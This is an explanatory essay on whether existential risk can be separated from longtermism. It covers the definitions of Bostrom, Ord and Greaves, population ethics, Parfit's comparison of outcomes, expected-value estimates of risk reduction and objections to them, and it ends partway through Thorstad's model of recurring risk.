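# Existential risk and longtermism: whether they can be separated, and why they are taught together

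## What existential risk and longtermism are

Existential risk is the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, and forecasters can try to estimate how large that danger is. Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A person can fear nuclear war because it would kill her and everyone she knows, without thinking about the far future at all. Someone who cares a great deal about the far future can believe that better political institutions would improve it more than bunkers or vaccines would.

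Writers and teachers nonetheless tend to present the two together, usually with longtermism as the reason to prevent existential catastrophe. The reasoning is that the future could contain far more people than have ever lived, so its loss would be immense. Whether the two ideas can be separated, and whether they should be taught together, depends first on what each term means.

### Catastrophes that end humanity's prospects, and catastrophes that do not

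The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

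The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The most familiar kind is human extinction, such as from an asteroid impact so large that nobody survived the aftermath. But an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify, even if billions of people lived under it.

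A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity, whether or not the survivors recover. Authors differ on how many people must die for an event to count. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, require at least 5 billion deaths. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia, followed by years of failed harvests, might kill that many people and still leave survivors who could rebuild.

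A global catastrophe can be much more likely than an existential one. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000. On those numbers, roughly one such war in fifty would cause an existential catastrophe. These figures are judgements, because no event has yet killed 5 billion people and forecasters have no past frequency to work from.

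"Risk" here means risk given what people know at the time. Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some of those involved worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule it out then.

### Longtermism and strong longtermism

The philosopher William MacAskill, who coined the word "longtermism", defines it in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the claim that making the longterm future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". According to strong longtermism, it is *the* key moral priority. Both definitions appear in *Longtermism*, a short guide from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is part of the effective altruism movement that looks for ways to do the most good per unit of money or time. A person who accepts only the weaker view can rank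 relieving poverty or pursuing justice just as high as influencing the longterm future.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, state the strong view as the claim that "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". By the far future they mean everything from some surprisingly distant date onwards, say a hundred years after the decision. Their exact version has two parts, and it covers only the most important decisions that people face today:

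- every option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future;
- every option that comes close to being the best overall brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

They apply the claim to how a society or an individual should spend money when no cause is off limits, and to which career a person should choose. They do not need it to hold for any other choice. They argue that the benefits available in the far future are many times larger than those available in the near future, which they do not regard as small. They defend the claim first about which options are best and then, with further premises, about what people ought to do.

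MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker view. He wrote that he was more confident of it and that, as things stand, the strong view recommends the same actions most of the time. He was replying to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (Alexander 2022), in which the blogger Scott Alexander advised effective altruists to talk to the public about existential risk instead of longtermism.

The meaning of "longtermism" is still unsettled. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a large academic collection with contributions from supporters and critics, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use the word on its own for the weaker view. The Global Priorities Institute's graduate syllabus, *Global Priorities Research* (2022), uses it for the thesis that long-term effects are "typically decisive in working out what to do now", which is much nearer to strong longtermism. Two students who both say they reject longtermism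 may therefore be rejecting different views.

### Expected value, population ethics and the person-affecting view

The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A programme that is certain to save 500 lives has an expected value of 500 lives. A programme with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million has an expected value of 1,000 lives, which is higher, although it will almost certainly save nobody. The same method gives an expected number of future people. In *Summary*, a digest of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley supposes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years in which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives in each century. Ten million centuries make 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and a thousandth of that is 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion. The longtermist argument for reducing existential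 risk relies heavily on numbers of this size, and philosophers dispute whether expected value is a sound guide when the probabilities are tiny.

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Most everyday comparisons involve a fixed population, such as the same patients receiving one treatment or another. But large policies alter when couples meet and conceive, and a child conceived a month later would have been a different child. After a few generations, a policy can therefore change who is alive and how many people there are, as well as how they fare. Suppose one policy leads to a billion people, each with a welfare of 10 on some scale, and another leads to two billion people, each with a welfare of 6 and a life worth living. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare,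 so it ranks the larger population higher, by 12 billion to 10 billion, while a theory based on average welfare ranks the smaller one higher. Greaves and MacAskill begin from total utilitarianism, though they argue that their conclusion also holds on several other views.

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. A couple's decision not to have a child harms nobody, however happy the child would have been. Thornley describes this attitude as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone then alive, but the absence of future generations adds no further loss. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people reject the premise that this absence would be an overwhelming moral loss, and the person-affecting view is one principled way of rejecting it.

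The view has a problem when a policy changes who will live. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and the waste sickens people three centuries later. If those people would never have existed under a more careful policy, and their lives are still worth living, the careless policy was not worse for any of them. Most people think it was wrong anyway, so defenders of the view have to refine it or accept that the policy was not wrong.

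The person-affecting view also affects what longtermism requires. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill described longtermism as the view that people should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction damages no such interests, because there would be no future generations to have them. A reader who holds that view could accept MacAskill's description in full without finding a reason in it to prevent extinction.

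### Parfit's three outcomes

Both literatures return to a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit's own answer was that the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater", in a passage quoted by Coghlan in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*

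Counting only deaths would give the opposite answer to Parfit's. In a world of 8 billion people, the lesser war kills 7.92 billion, and killing the remaining 80 million as well adds about one per cent to the toll. Parfit's answer therefore has to depend on what the survivors make possible, and it assumes that they would recover. If they were bound to die out eventually, the lesser war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

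Rendall, a scholar at the University of Nottingham, thinks the most obvious loss if the last survivors died would be all the meaningful and enjoyable lives that extinction would prevent. He cites one estimate that total destruction would be something like a million times worse if measured by the number of people who would never live. Coghlan instead takes Parfit to be thinking primarily of progress in moral philosophy, which Parfit believed had barely begun, and extends the point to science, art and other human achievements. Someone who doubts that additional happy lives make the world better may still regard the end of those pursuits as a grave loss, but someone with a strict person-affecting view has no reason to agree with Parfit on either ground and will side with the majority he described.

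### A shared ancestry

Parfit also argued against giving future harms less weight just because they are in the future. Economists often apply a social discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit or loss by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5% a year, Parfit wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. With annual compounding, the figure is closer to 300 million. He agreed that people should give less weight to predictions that are less likely to come true, but because of their low probability, not because of their date. If dates do not matter in themselves, people who live thousands of years from now count as much as people alive today, which is a premise of most longtermist arguments.

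Bostrom named existential risk in 2002. As Greaves and MacAskill summarise his 2003 paper, total utilitarianism implies that people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk* and recommended a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In the same year the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory.

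This second line of thought still had no name of its own, and people who cared about the long-run future commonly said they were interested in reducing existential risk. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017, partly because the old label conflated concern for the long-run future with work on existential risk. Someone might work on existential risk purely for the sake of people now alive, if the risk was high and cheap to reduce, while someone else might try to improve the long-run future by changing values or political institutions. His first definition was close to what he now calls strong longtermism. He later used "longtermism" on its own for the weaker claim, which he expected far more people to find attractive.

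Two books then introduced the ideas to general readers. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk and includes the longtermist argument for reducing it. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is about longtermism and treats existential risk as one of its main applications. Readers of either book would therefore have met both ideas together, within five years of MacAskill's attempt to separate them.

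### Four positions and three questions

A person can accept or reject longtermism and can give existential risk high priority or not, and all four combinations are consistent. Greaves and MacAskill accept longtermism and treat reducing extinction risk as a leading example of what it recommends. Other longtermists may put their effort elsewhere. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) discusses faster economic growth, better moral values and institutions, and philanthropists saving money for later use. The economist Tyler Cowen comes close to this position, since he regards faster economic and technological progress as one of the best ways to improve the long-run future, but someone can support growth and still give survival high priority.

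The people who have argued most clearly for taking existential risk seriously without longtermism do not reject longtermism. Shulman and Thornley hold that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all, but they address longtermists as allies. Alexander calls longtermism an interesting philosophy and objects mainly to using it to persuade the public. The position belongs more naturally to a voter who reads their arguments and cares only about people alive today. Other people oppose both ideas outright. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, condemns longtermists for letting the number of possible future people outweigh present suffering, and for dismissing hazards that could kill huge numbers without ending humanity.

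| | Gives existential risk high priority | Does not give it high priority |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts longtermism** | Greaves and MacAskill | Tyler Cowen, on one reading: growth comes first |
| **Rejects longtermism** | A voter who counts only people alive today and accepts the risk estimates that Shulman and Thornley use | The essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism* |

All four positions are consistent, but that leaves open how closely the ideas are related. One question is whether either concept contains the other. Ord's definition refers to humanity's "long-term potential", and a critic may suspect that nobody can describe an existential catastrophe without already valuing the far future. A second question is whether one justifies the other. If longtermism is false, the case for preventing existential catastrophe might collapse or only shrink. A third is whether teachers should present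 the two together, since a student who rejects longtermism may then dismiss existential risk as well.

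## Whether the definition of existential risk already assumes longtermism

Many people who work on existential risk say that nobody needs longtermism to justify it. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer who used to say the same, argues that this is true only of extinction. The argument starts from Ord's definition and runs roughly as follows:

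1. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.
2. The idea of long-term potential has content only for someone who thinks that the far future matters.
3. To think that the far future matters in this way is to be a longtermist.
4. Therefore anyone concerned about existential risk is, by definition, a longtermist.

The post exempts extinction from its argument because the deaths of 8 billion people would be terrible on any ordinary view. The argument covers other events, such as values becoming fixed for good, an irreversible loss of technology, or anything else that stops humanity from ever reaching technological maturity. But the post concedes that extinction attracts most of the attention and money, so the argument doesn't apply to most of the actual work on existential risk.

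The word "long-term" in the definition describes what humanity would lose, not when the threat would arrive. An engineered pandemic next year could destroy prospects that stretch over a million years, and a longtermist has as much reason to fear it as anyone. Alexander advises talking about existential risk instead of longtermism, but under this definition both terms refer to the distant future. A campaigner who wanted to leave out the distant future would have to talk about an imminent risk of human extinction.

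### What a term refers to and why a person cares

The second premise is false if it is about understanding. An atheist can explain what a Catholic means by mortal sin, and someone who doesn't care about the year 3000 can see that a permanent dictatorship would deprive people living then of freedom.

It is more plausible as a claim about caring, but then the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a museum fire will kill forty visitors and destroy the only copies of several medieval manuscripts unless someone puts it out. A firefighter with no interest in manuscripts still has enough reason to put it out. Similarly, a virus that killed everyone would end 8 billion lives and destroy humanity's long-term potential, and a person can try to stop it purely to save those lives.

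But the firefighter's reasons do affect which fires she cares about. She would fight just as hard if the manuscripts were safe in another building, but would have little reason to risk her life if the museum were empty. Similarly, someone who cares only about people alive today would oppose a war that killed 95% of them almost as strongly as they would oppose extinction, even if the survivors were sure to recover. The same person might be indifferent to an existential catastrophe that harmed nobody now living. So the argument does support the narrower conclusion that a person needs some concern for the long-term future to treat existential catastrophes as a single class, separate from all other disasters.

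### Which catastrophes look like disasters without longtermist values

The importance of that conclusion depends on how many existential catastrophes would also harm people now alive. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) divides these catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, which he defines as a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. The table adds two less dramatic cases that his definition can also cover, and shows how someone who counts only people alive today would judge each case.

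| Case | What people now alive would lose | Is it a disaster if only they count? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Their lives | Yes |
| Unrecoverable collapse | For many, their lives; for the rest, modern medicine, food supplies and safety | Yes, but no worse than a collapse that ends after they have died |
| Permanent tyranny | Their freedom | Yes, but no worse than a tyranny that ends after they have died |
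| Technological stagnation | Cures and comforts that would have arrived in their lifetimes | Hardly |
| A comfortable but mediocre future | Little or nothing | No |

Collapse is the case where people disagree most about how much concern for people alive now can justify. One reader of the forum post objected that an irreversible loss of technology would be incredibly bad for them, so nobody needs longtermism to oppose it. Another answered that many other problems are incredibly bad for them too, and that this one becomes a higher priority only if the long-term future has some weight. The second reader's argument is stronger if the question is about priorities. Ord also thinks that people who see no intrinsic value in the existence of future generations would still want to prevent collapse. Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, replies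 that Ord overstates this. Some philosophers hold an "asymmetry" principle, on which there is a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. Aird points out that these philosophers may not consider it important to prevent a collapse if life afterward would still be worth living.

A tyranny could be even harder to recognise. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a totalitarian regime might take power with little or no bloodshed or economic damage. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a world dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow, though only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else joins the resistance or hopes it succeeds, and lives exactly as they would under a regime that was going to fall in two hundred years. The difference between the permanent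 regime and the temporary one matters only to someone who cares about people born after the temporary one would have fallen.

Stagnation and mediocrity need not involve any visible harm. Ord says that irrevocably giving up further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential is far greater than what it has achieved so far. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, even though the child may not suffer at the time. His other examples include a world that never recognises some serious form of injustice, and one where people willingly replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

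Even extinction may not kill anyone now alive if it comes late enough. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the deaths. If carbon emissions this century made it certain that the Earth would become uninhabitable in 2500, the catastrophe would happen this century, although everyone now alive would have died of other causes. Another reader of the forum post observed that most current work on existential risk requires people to care only about their grandchildren or great-grandchildren, and that the rest perhaps requires them to care about the next thousand years. Both go beyond self-interest but are much less than most longtermists ask for, and caring about the next thousand years would be enough reason to prevent the catastrophe in this example.

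### The definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves

The first premise uses Ord's definition, and other definitions draw the boundary differently. When he proposed his 2002 definition, Bostrom divided the possibilities into four groups:

- "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly;
- "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a form of life with capacities far beyond those of present humans;
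- "shrieks", in which posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable;
- "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value.

Three of the four definitions mention posthumanity, so a reader who would not regret humans staying as they are will not consider every crunch a catastrophe.

Bostrom's 2013 version covers only "premature" extinction and defines the lost potential as potential for "desirable future development", two changes that solve problems. Greaves notes that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will no longer support life, and this is not a catastrophe anyone could prevent. It would also not be a catastrophe if human beings slowly evolved into a different species that was just as intelligent and sentient. The philosopher Émile Torres had called this difficulty the "Problem of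 Good Extinction" in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Ord's shorter definition deals with it by using "humanity" as shorthand for intelligent life that originated on Earth, and does not mention extinction separately because extinction obviously destroys potential.

The definition leaves open how much potential humanity must lose for a catastrophe to count as existential. Ord leaves the threshold vague but says that very little potential can remain. Convergence Analysis, in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, proposes "the vast majority" and puts smaller permanent losses in a different category. On either account, a future permanently 30% worse than it could have been would therefore not be an existential catastrophe, however many people it affected.

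Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, humanity would lose no potential under a global dictatorship that had a 1% chance of falling, because the best future would still be possible. The second is the expected value humanity would achieve if it followed the best possible policy. This would exclude many of the cases that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a catastrophe because humanity will not follow anything like the best policy. The third is simply expected value, and Greaves thinks it is clearer to put that into the definition directly. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

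She also states this as an inequality. Let *E* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *E<sub>C</sub>* the expected value if event *C* happened, and *E<sub>X</sub>* the expected value if humanity died out at once and painlessly. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E<sub>C</sub>* > α(*E* − *E<sub>X</sub>*),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose that *E* is 100 and *E<sub>X</sub>* is 0, and that the dictatorship is worth 2 if it lasts and 100 if it falls. With a 1% chance of falling, *E<sub>C</sub>* is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or 2.98. The loss is about 97, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. The calculation measures what an event would cause and ignores what it would merely reveal. When the resistance discovers that the regime is permanent, the news is terrible, but the discovery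 itself is not the catastrophe.

Greaves requires the loss to be permanent to exclude an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an enormous number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh all the good expected to follow, but most writers on existential risk don't mean this kind of event. Bostrom's definitions already require permanence, and Ord makes clear that he intends it too.

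The inequality doesn't specify whose welfare counts towards the value of the future, so a person who cares only about people alive today can count only their welfare. Extinction still qualifies, because it is the benchmark. But at the 90% threshold, a war that killed 95% of the world's population would now qualify too, even if the survivors rebuilt everything, because the loss of those lives would be permanent. A climate disaster in 2500 would no longer qualify.

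Bostrom made a similar point in 2002. If "desirable" refers especially to people now alive, he wrote, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He left the question of values open. The definitions can therefore work without longtermism, but they would then cover a different set of events from the one Bostrom, Ord and Greaves had in mind.

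Greaves assumes for simplicity that early extinction would be enormously bad, and she accepts that people who deny this would need a different benchmark. She expects that they would still want the concept of existential risk. For example, someone who thinks preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness may be unsure whether extinction would be bad, but still has strong reason to fear a permanent tyranny.

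### How broad a view longtermism is

The third premise depends on what "longtermism" means. Strong longtermism is easy to separate from concern about existential risk. *A case against strong longtermism*, another forum post, rejects the strong view but still calls for a consensus in favour of reducing existential risk, based on many different values rather than on speculation about how many people will live in the future. The weaker longtermism that MacAskill defines is somewhat harder to separate, because anyone who ranks humanity's lost future among the worst things about extinction comes close to accepting it.

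Ord prefers an even broader definition. In his response to Shulman and Thornley, he considered a person moved by Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the generations, who thinks it would be especially bad to be the generation that broke the chain after 10,000 others. Ord is inclined to call her a longtermist too, although her reason comes from the past and she may never have thought about how many people could live in the future. *Ethics of existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the same forum, lists the five moral foundations that Ord discusses in his book, which draw on the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's cosmic significance. If longtermism includes reasons from the past as well as the future, fewer people can give existential risk a high priority without being longtermists. If it includes every view on which the end of humanity is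 worse than the sum of the deaths, almost the only people who can do so are those who count only harm to the living.

A definition that broad makes the third premise true and counts the Burkean as a longtermist, but it gives her no new reason to prevent extinction. She could still reject everything Greaves and MacAskill say about the value of the far future. The definition also classifies people by what they value, regardless of how much they value it. Someone who thinks that protecting forests is one of ten equally important causes, and spends her time on the other nine, would not usually be called an environmentalist. Someone who puts existential risk on a similar list might not be a longtermist either. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" partly to distinguish it from work on existential risk, and Ord's broad definition blurs that distinction.

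### Whose vision of the future

Some critics accept that the concept of existential risk contains longtermist values, and distrust it for that reason. Torres, who later became one of longtermism's best-known opponents, objects to the idea that extinction involves a further harm, the loss of "potential", beyond the suffering and deaths it causes. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. Researchers who follow it define existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value, measured by the standards of utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism (the hope that technology will allow people to transcend their present nature). Cremer and Kemp argue that most people do not share these values, which makes them a weak basis for the work of researchers who claim to speak for humanity. They add that the approach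 suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risk.

CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University that studies apocalyptic thought, argues that if curtailing the potential of intelligent life is an existential risk, then so is any social or political movement that would hold back technological progress towards a utopia. Bostrom's own examples support this reading, since they include a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world and permanently stops progress. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition excludes genocide. It does, but this is an objection to the label more than to Bostrom's view of genocide, since he wrote that a risk humanity could survive may still be very serious.

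Defenders of longtermism reply to Torres that "potential" is not an abstraction, because it stands for billions of people who would have fallen in love, listened to music and laughed at jokes. This explains why they value potential, but it will not persuade someone with a person-affecting view. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* concedes that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are right, but argues that newer work, especially Ord's, avoids them. This is partly true of Ord's definition, which does not mention posthumanity, and Ord deliberately leaves open how the possible futures determine humanity's potential. But to judge whether stagnation is an existential catastrophe, a reader still has to decide how good the alternatives would have been, and Ord's definition cannot settle that.

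Others reply to Cremer and Kemp that it is fine for one moral outlook to be unusually common in a small field, because people with other outlooks dominate most other fields. This is a fair defence of how researchers spend their own time. It is weaker if a government adopts the researchers' definition, because citizens who reject the values behind it would be paying to prevent outcomes they do not regard as disasters.

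A purely descriptive definition might avoid the dispute, and Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that one could have advantages, but she is not convinced. With a descriptive definition, people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, while with an evaluative one they can agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and disagree about which events count. She does not think either is clearly better for discussion. The only descriptive definitions she knows of cover only extinction, which she considers too narrow.

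The narrower term "extinction" suits someone who only wants to talk about everybody dying, and Convergence Analysis recommends using it whenever a speaker means extinction. A speaker who does so also needs probability estimates for extinction alone. *X-risk as a focus for neartermism*, a forum comment that favours separating existential risk from longtermism, quotes Ord's estimate as a one-in-six chance of human extinction in the next century. As another reader pointed out, Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, so it also includes unrecoverable collapse and other outcomes in which people survive.

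## The longtermist argument for reducing existential risk, and where it can fail

A definition of existential catastrophe doesn't tell anyone how much to spend on preventing one. Longtermists usually answer that question with an argument about numbers:

1. The future may contain a vast number of people.
2. Their lives would, on the whole, be good.
3. An outcome with more good lives in it is better, however far in the future those lives are.
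4. People today can change the probability that those lives take place.
5. The value of doing so is the change in probability multiplied by the value at stake.
6. Therefore even a very small cut in existential risk has enormous value.

### Bostrom's astronomical waste

An early version of the argument, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), began by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people. The supercluster could then hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, so more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If computers could run conscious minds, he estimated the loss at about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives a second.

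Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make technology as safe as possible, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to develop it as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today could hasten or delay settlement only by years or decades. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would waste 1% of its value. Raising the chance of never settling it by one percentage point would waste just as much in expectation. Bostrom therefore estimated that, to a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He thought someone who counts only people who will exist anyway would have to weigh safety against speed, because everyone now alive could die of old age if progress is slow.

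### Greaves and MacAskill's figures

Greaves and MacAskill compare insecticide-treated bednets with efforts to protect the far future. They use bednets as a rough upper limit on how much good money can do in the near future. Bednets save about one life from malaria per $4,000 spent, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill's population figures depend on where people live and whether digital minds are possible. Ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years would make 10<sup>14</sup> lives. Settling the solar system could make 10<sup>27</sup>, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds could make 10<sup>45</sup>. These numbers differ so much that the expected number of lives depends mostly on the largest scenario a person thinks possible. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> to it. Pessimistic possibilities reduce it far less,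 since a 50% chance that nobody else will ever live only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, but they repeat their calculations with 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>.

For pandemics, they average two earlier estimates to get a 1-in-22,000 chance of extinction in the next hundred years. They suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk. Each $100 would then lower the chance of extinction by about 2 in 10<sup>16</sup>. With 10<sup>24</sup> future lives at stake, that would save about 200 million lives in expectation. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100 for each of their examples.

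| What the money buys | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's survey of large asteroids, begun in 1996 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems that reduce pandemic risk | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Work to make superintelligent AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
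| Bednets (near-future benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The case is much weaker if there will be only 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. A dollar spent on bednets then does slightly more good than one spent on reducing pandemic risk, and far more than one spent on further asteroid detection. The original asteroid survey still does better than bednets, but NASA has already paid for most of it. For the remaining example, AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would reduce that chance by 1%, to 0.099%. They consider both figures conservative but acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence to base them on.

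The figures are also for additional spending at a time when the world spends very little on these problems. Greaves and MacAskill are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the best long-term projects already received 10% of the world's output. Greaves and Tarsney likewise think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and that a more expansive form would need further support.

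### Who rejects each premise

Some philosophers doubt that future lives would be good. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. If he is right, or if future people would mostly be miserable, preventing extinction makes things worse. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a superintelligent AI, or a dictator who controlled one, might rule a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. Improving that future would be good whether or not its inhabitants had lives worth living. In doing so, they defend longtermism but give up the claim that longtermists should always want humanity to survive.

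Greaves and MacAskill give a similar reply to people with a person-affecting view, who reject the premise that more good lives make an outcome better. They concede that whether preventing extinction does more good than the best near-future projects may depend on a controversial view in population ethics. They also concede that their argument fails if future welfare counts for even slightly less each year simply because it comes later. Few philosophers accept such a discount, but in a survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

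Other critics doubt that people today can predictably influence the far future. The effects of most decisions become harder to predict further into the future, and Greaves and MacAskill agree that the near future therefore matters most for many decisions. They think extinction is different because it is a "persistent state", one that tends to last once the world enters it. Once extinct, humanity would almost certainly never evolve again, so preventing extinction next year would still make a difference in a million years.

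But persistence does not help someone who cannot tell which actions make extinction less likely. A medieval longtermist might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people should include unknown possibilities in their estimates and act on the best estimates available. They admit that the probabilities are partly arbitrary. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.001% reduction in that chance for $1 billion, AI safety work would save only 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable but accept that others disagree.

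Ranking choices by expected value gives results that many people find hard to accept. Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles when the prize is large enough. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found that rejecting fanaticism has problems too. Imagine a series of options that starts with a certain benefit, where each step slightly lowers the chance of winning and makes the prize far larger. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the certain benefit to the remote chance at the end must, at some step, refuse a tiny drop in probability no matter how much larger the prize becomes.

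Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities may not be small enough to raise the problem of fanaticism. They estimate that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is higher than the 1-in-a-million risks that people wear cycle helmets to avoid. They are less confident about individuals, since a $10,000 donation might change the probability by only 1 in 10 billion. They list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case, along with the difficulty of predicting far-future effects and the cost-effectiveness figures.

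Finally, someone could accept all five premises and still deny that people ought to act on the conclusion. Some philosophers think tiny benefits to many people cannot together outweigh a large benefit to one person. Others think duties to repair past injustices come before duties to people in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that ordinary moral limits and permissions matter less when the stakes are very high, as in wartime, but they do not claim that the far future could justify atrocities.

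Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that many such objections are hard to sustain if reducing existential risk is orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. We might have a duty to repair an injustice even when we could do ten times as much good elsewhere, but it is harder to believe that the duty would still hold if we could do a million times as much. Thorstad therefore accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument, and disputes the calculations of how much good reducing existential risk would do.

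### What this century's survival is worth if the danger continues

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same probability of an existential catastrophe, *r*. The model treats every such catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value happens afterwards. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next two with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

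*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The probability of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value, *v*, and the expected value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. These add up to *v*/*r*, so the gain is

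*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

For example, if *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%. The expected value of the future rises from 4*v* to 4.1*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*.

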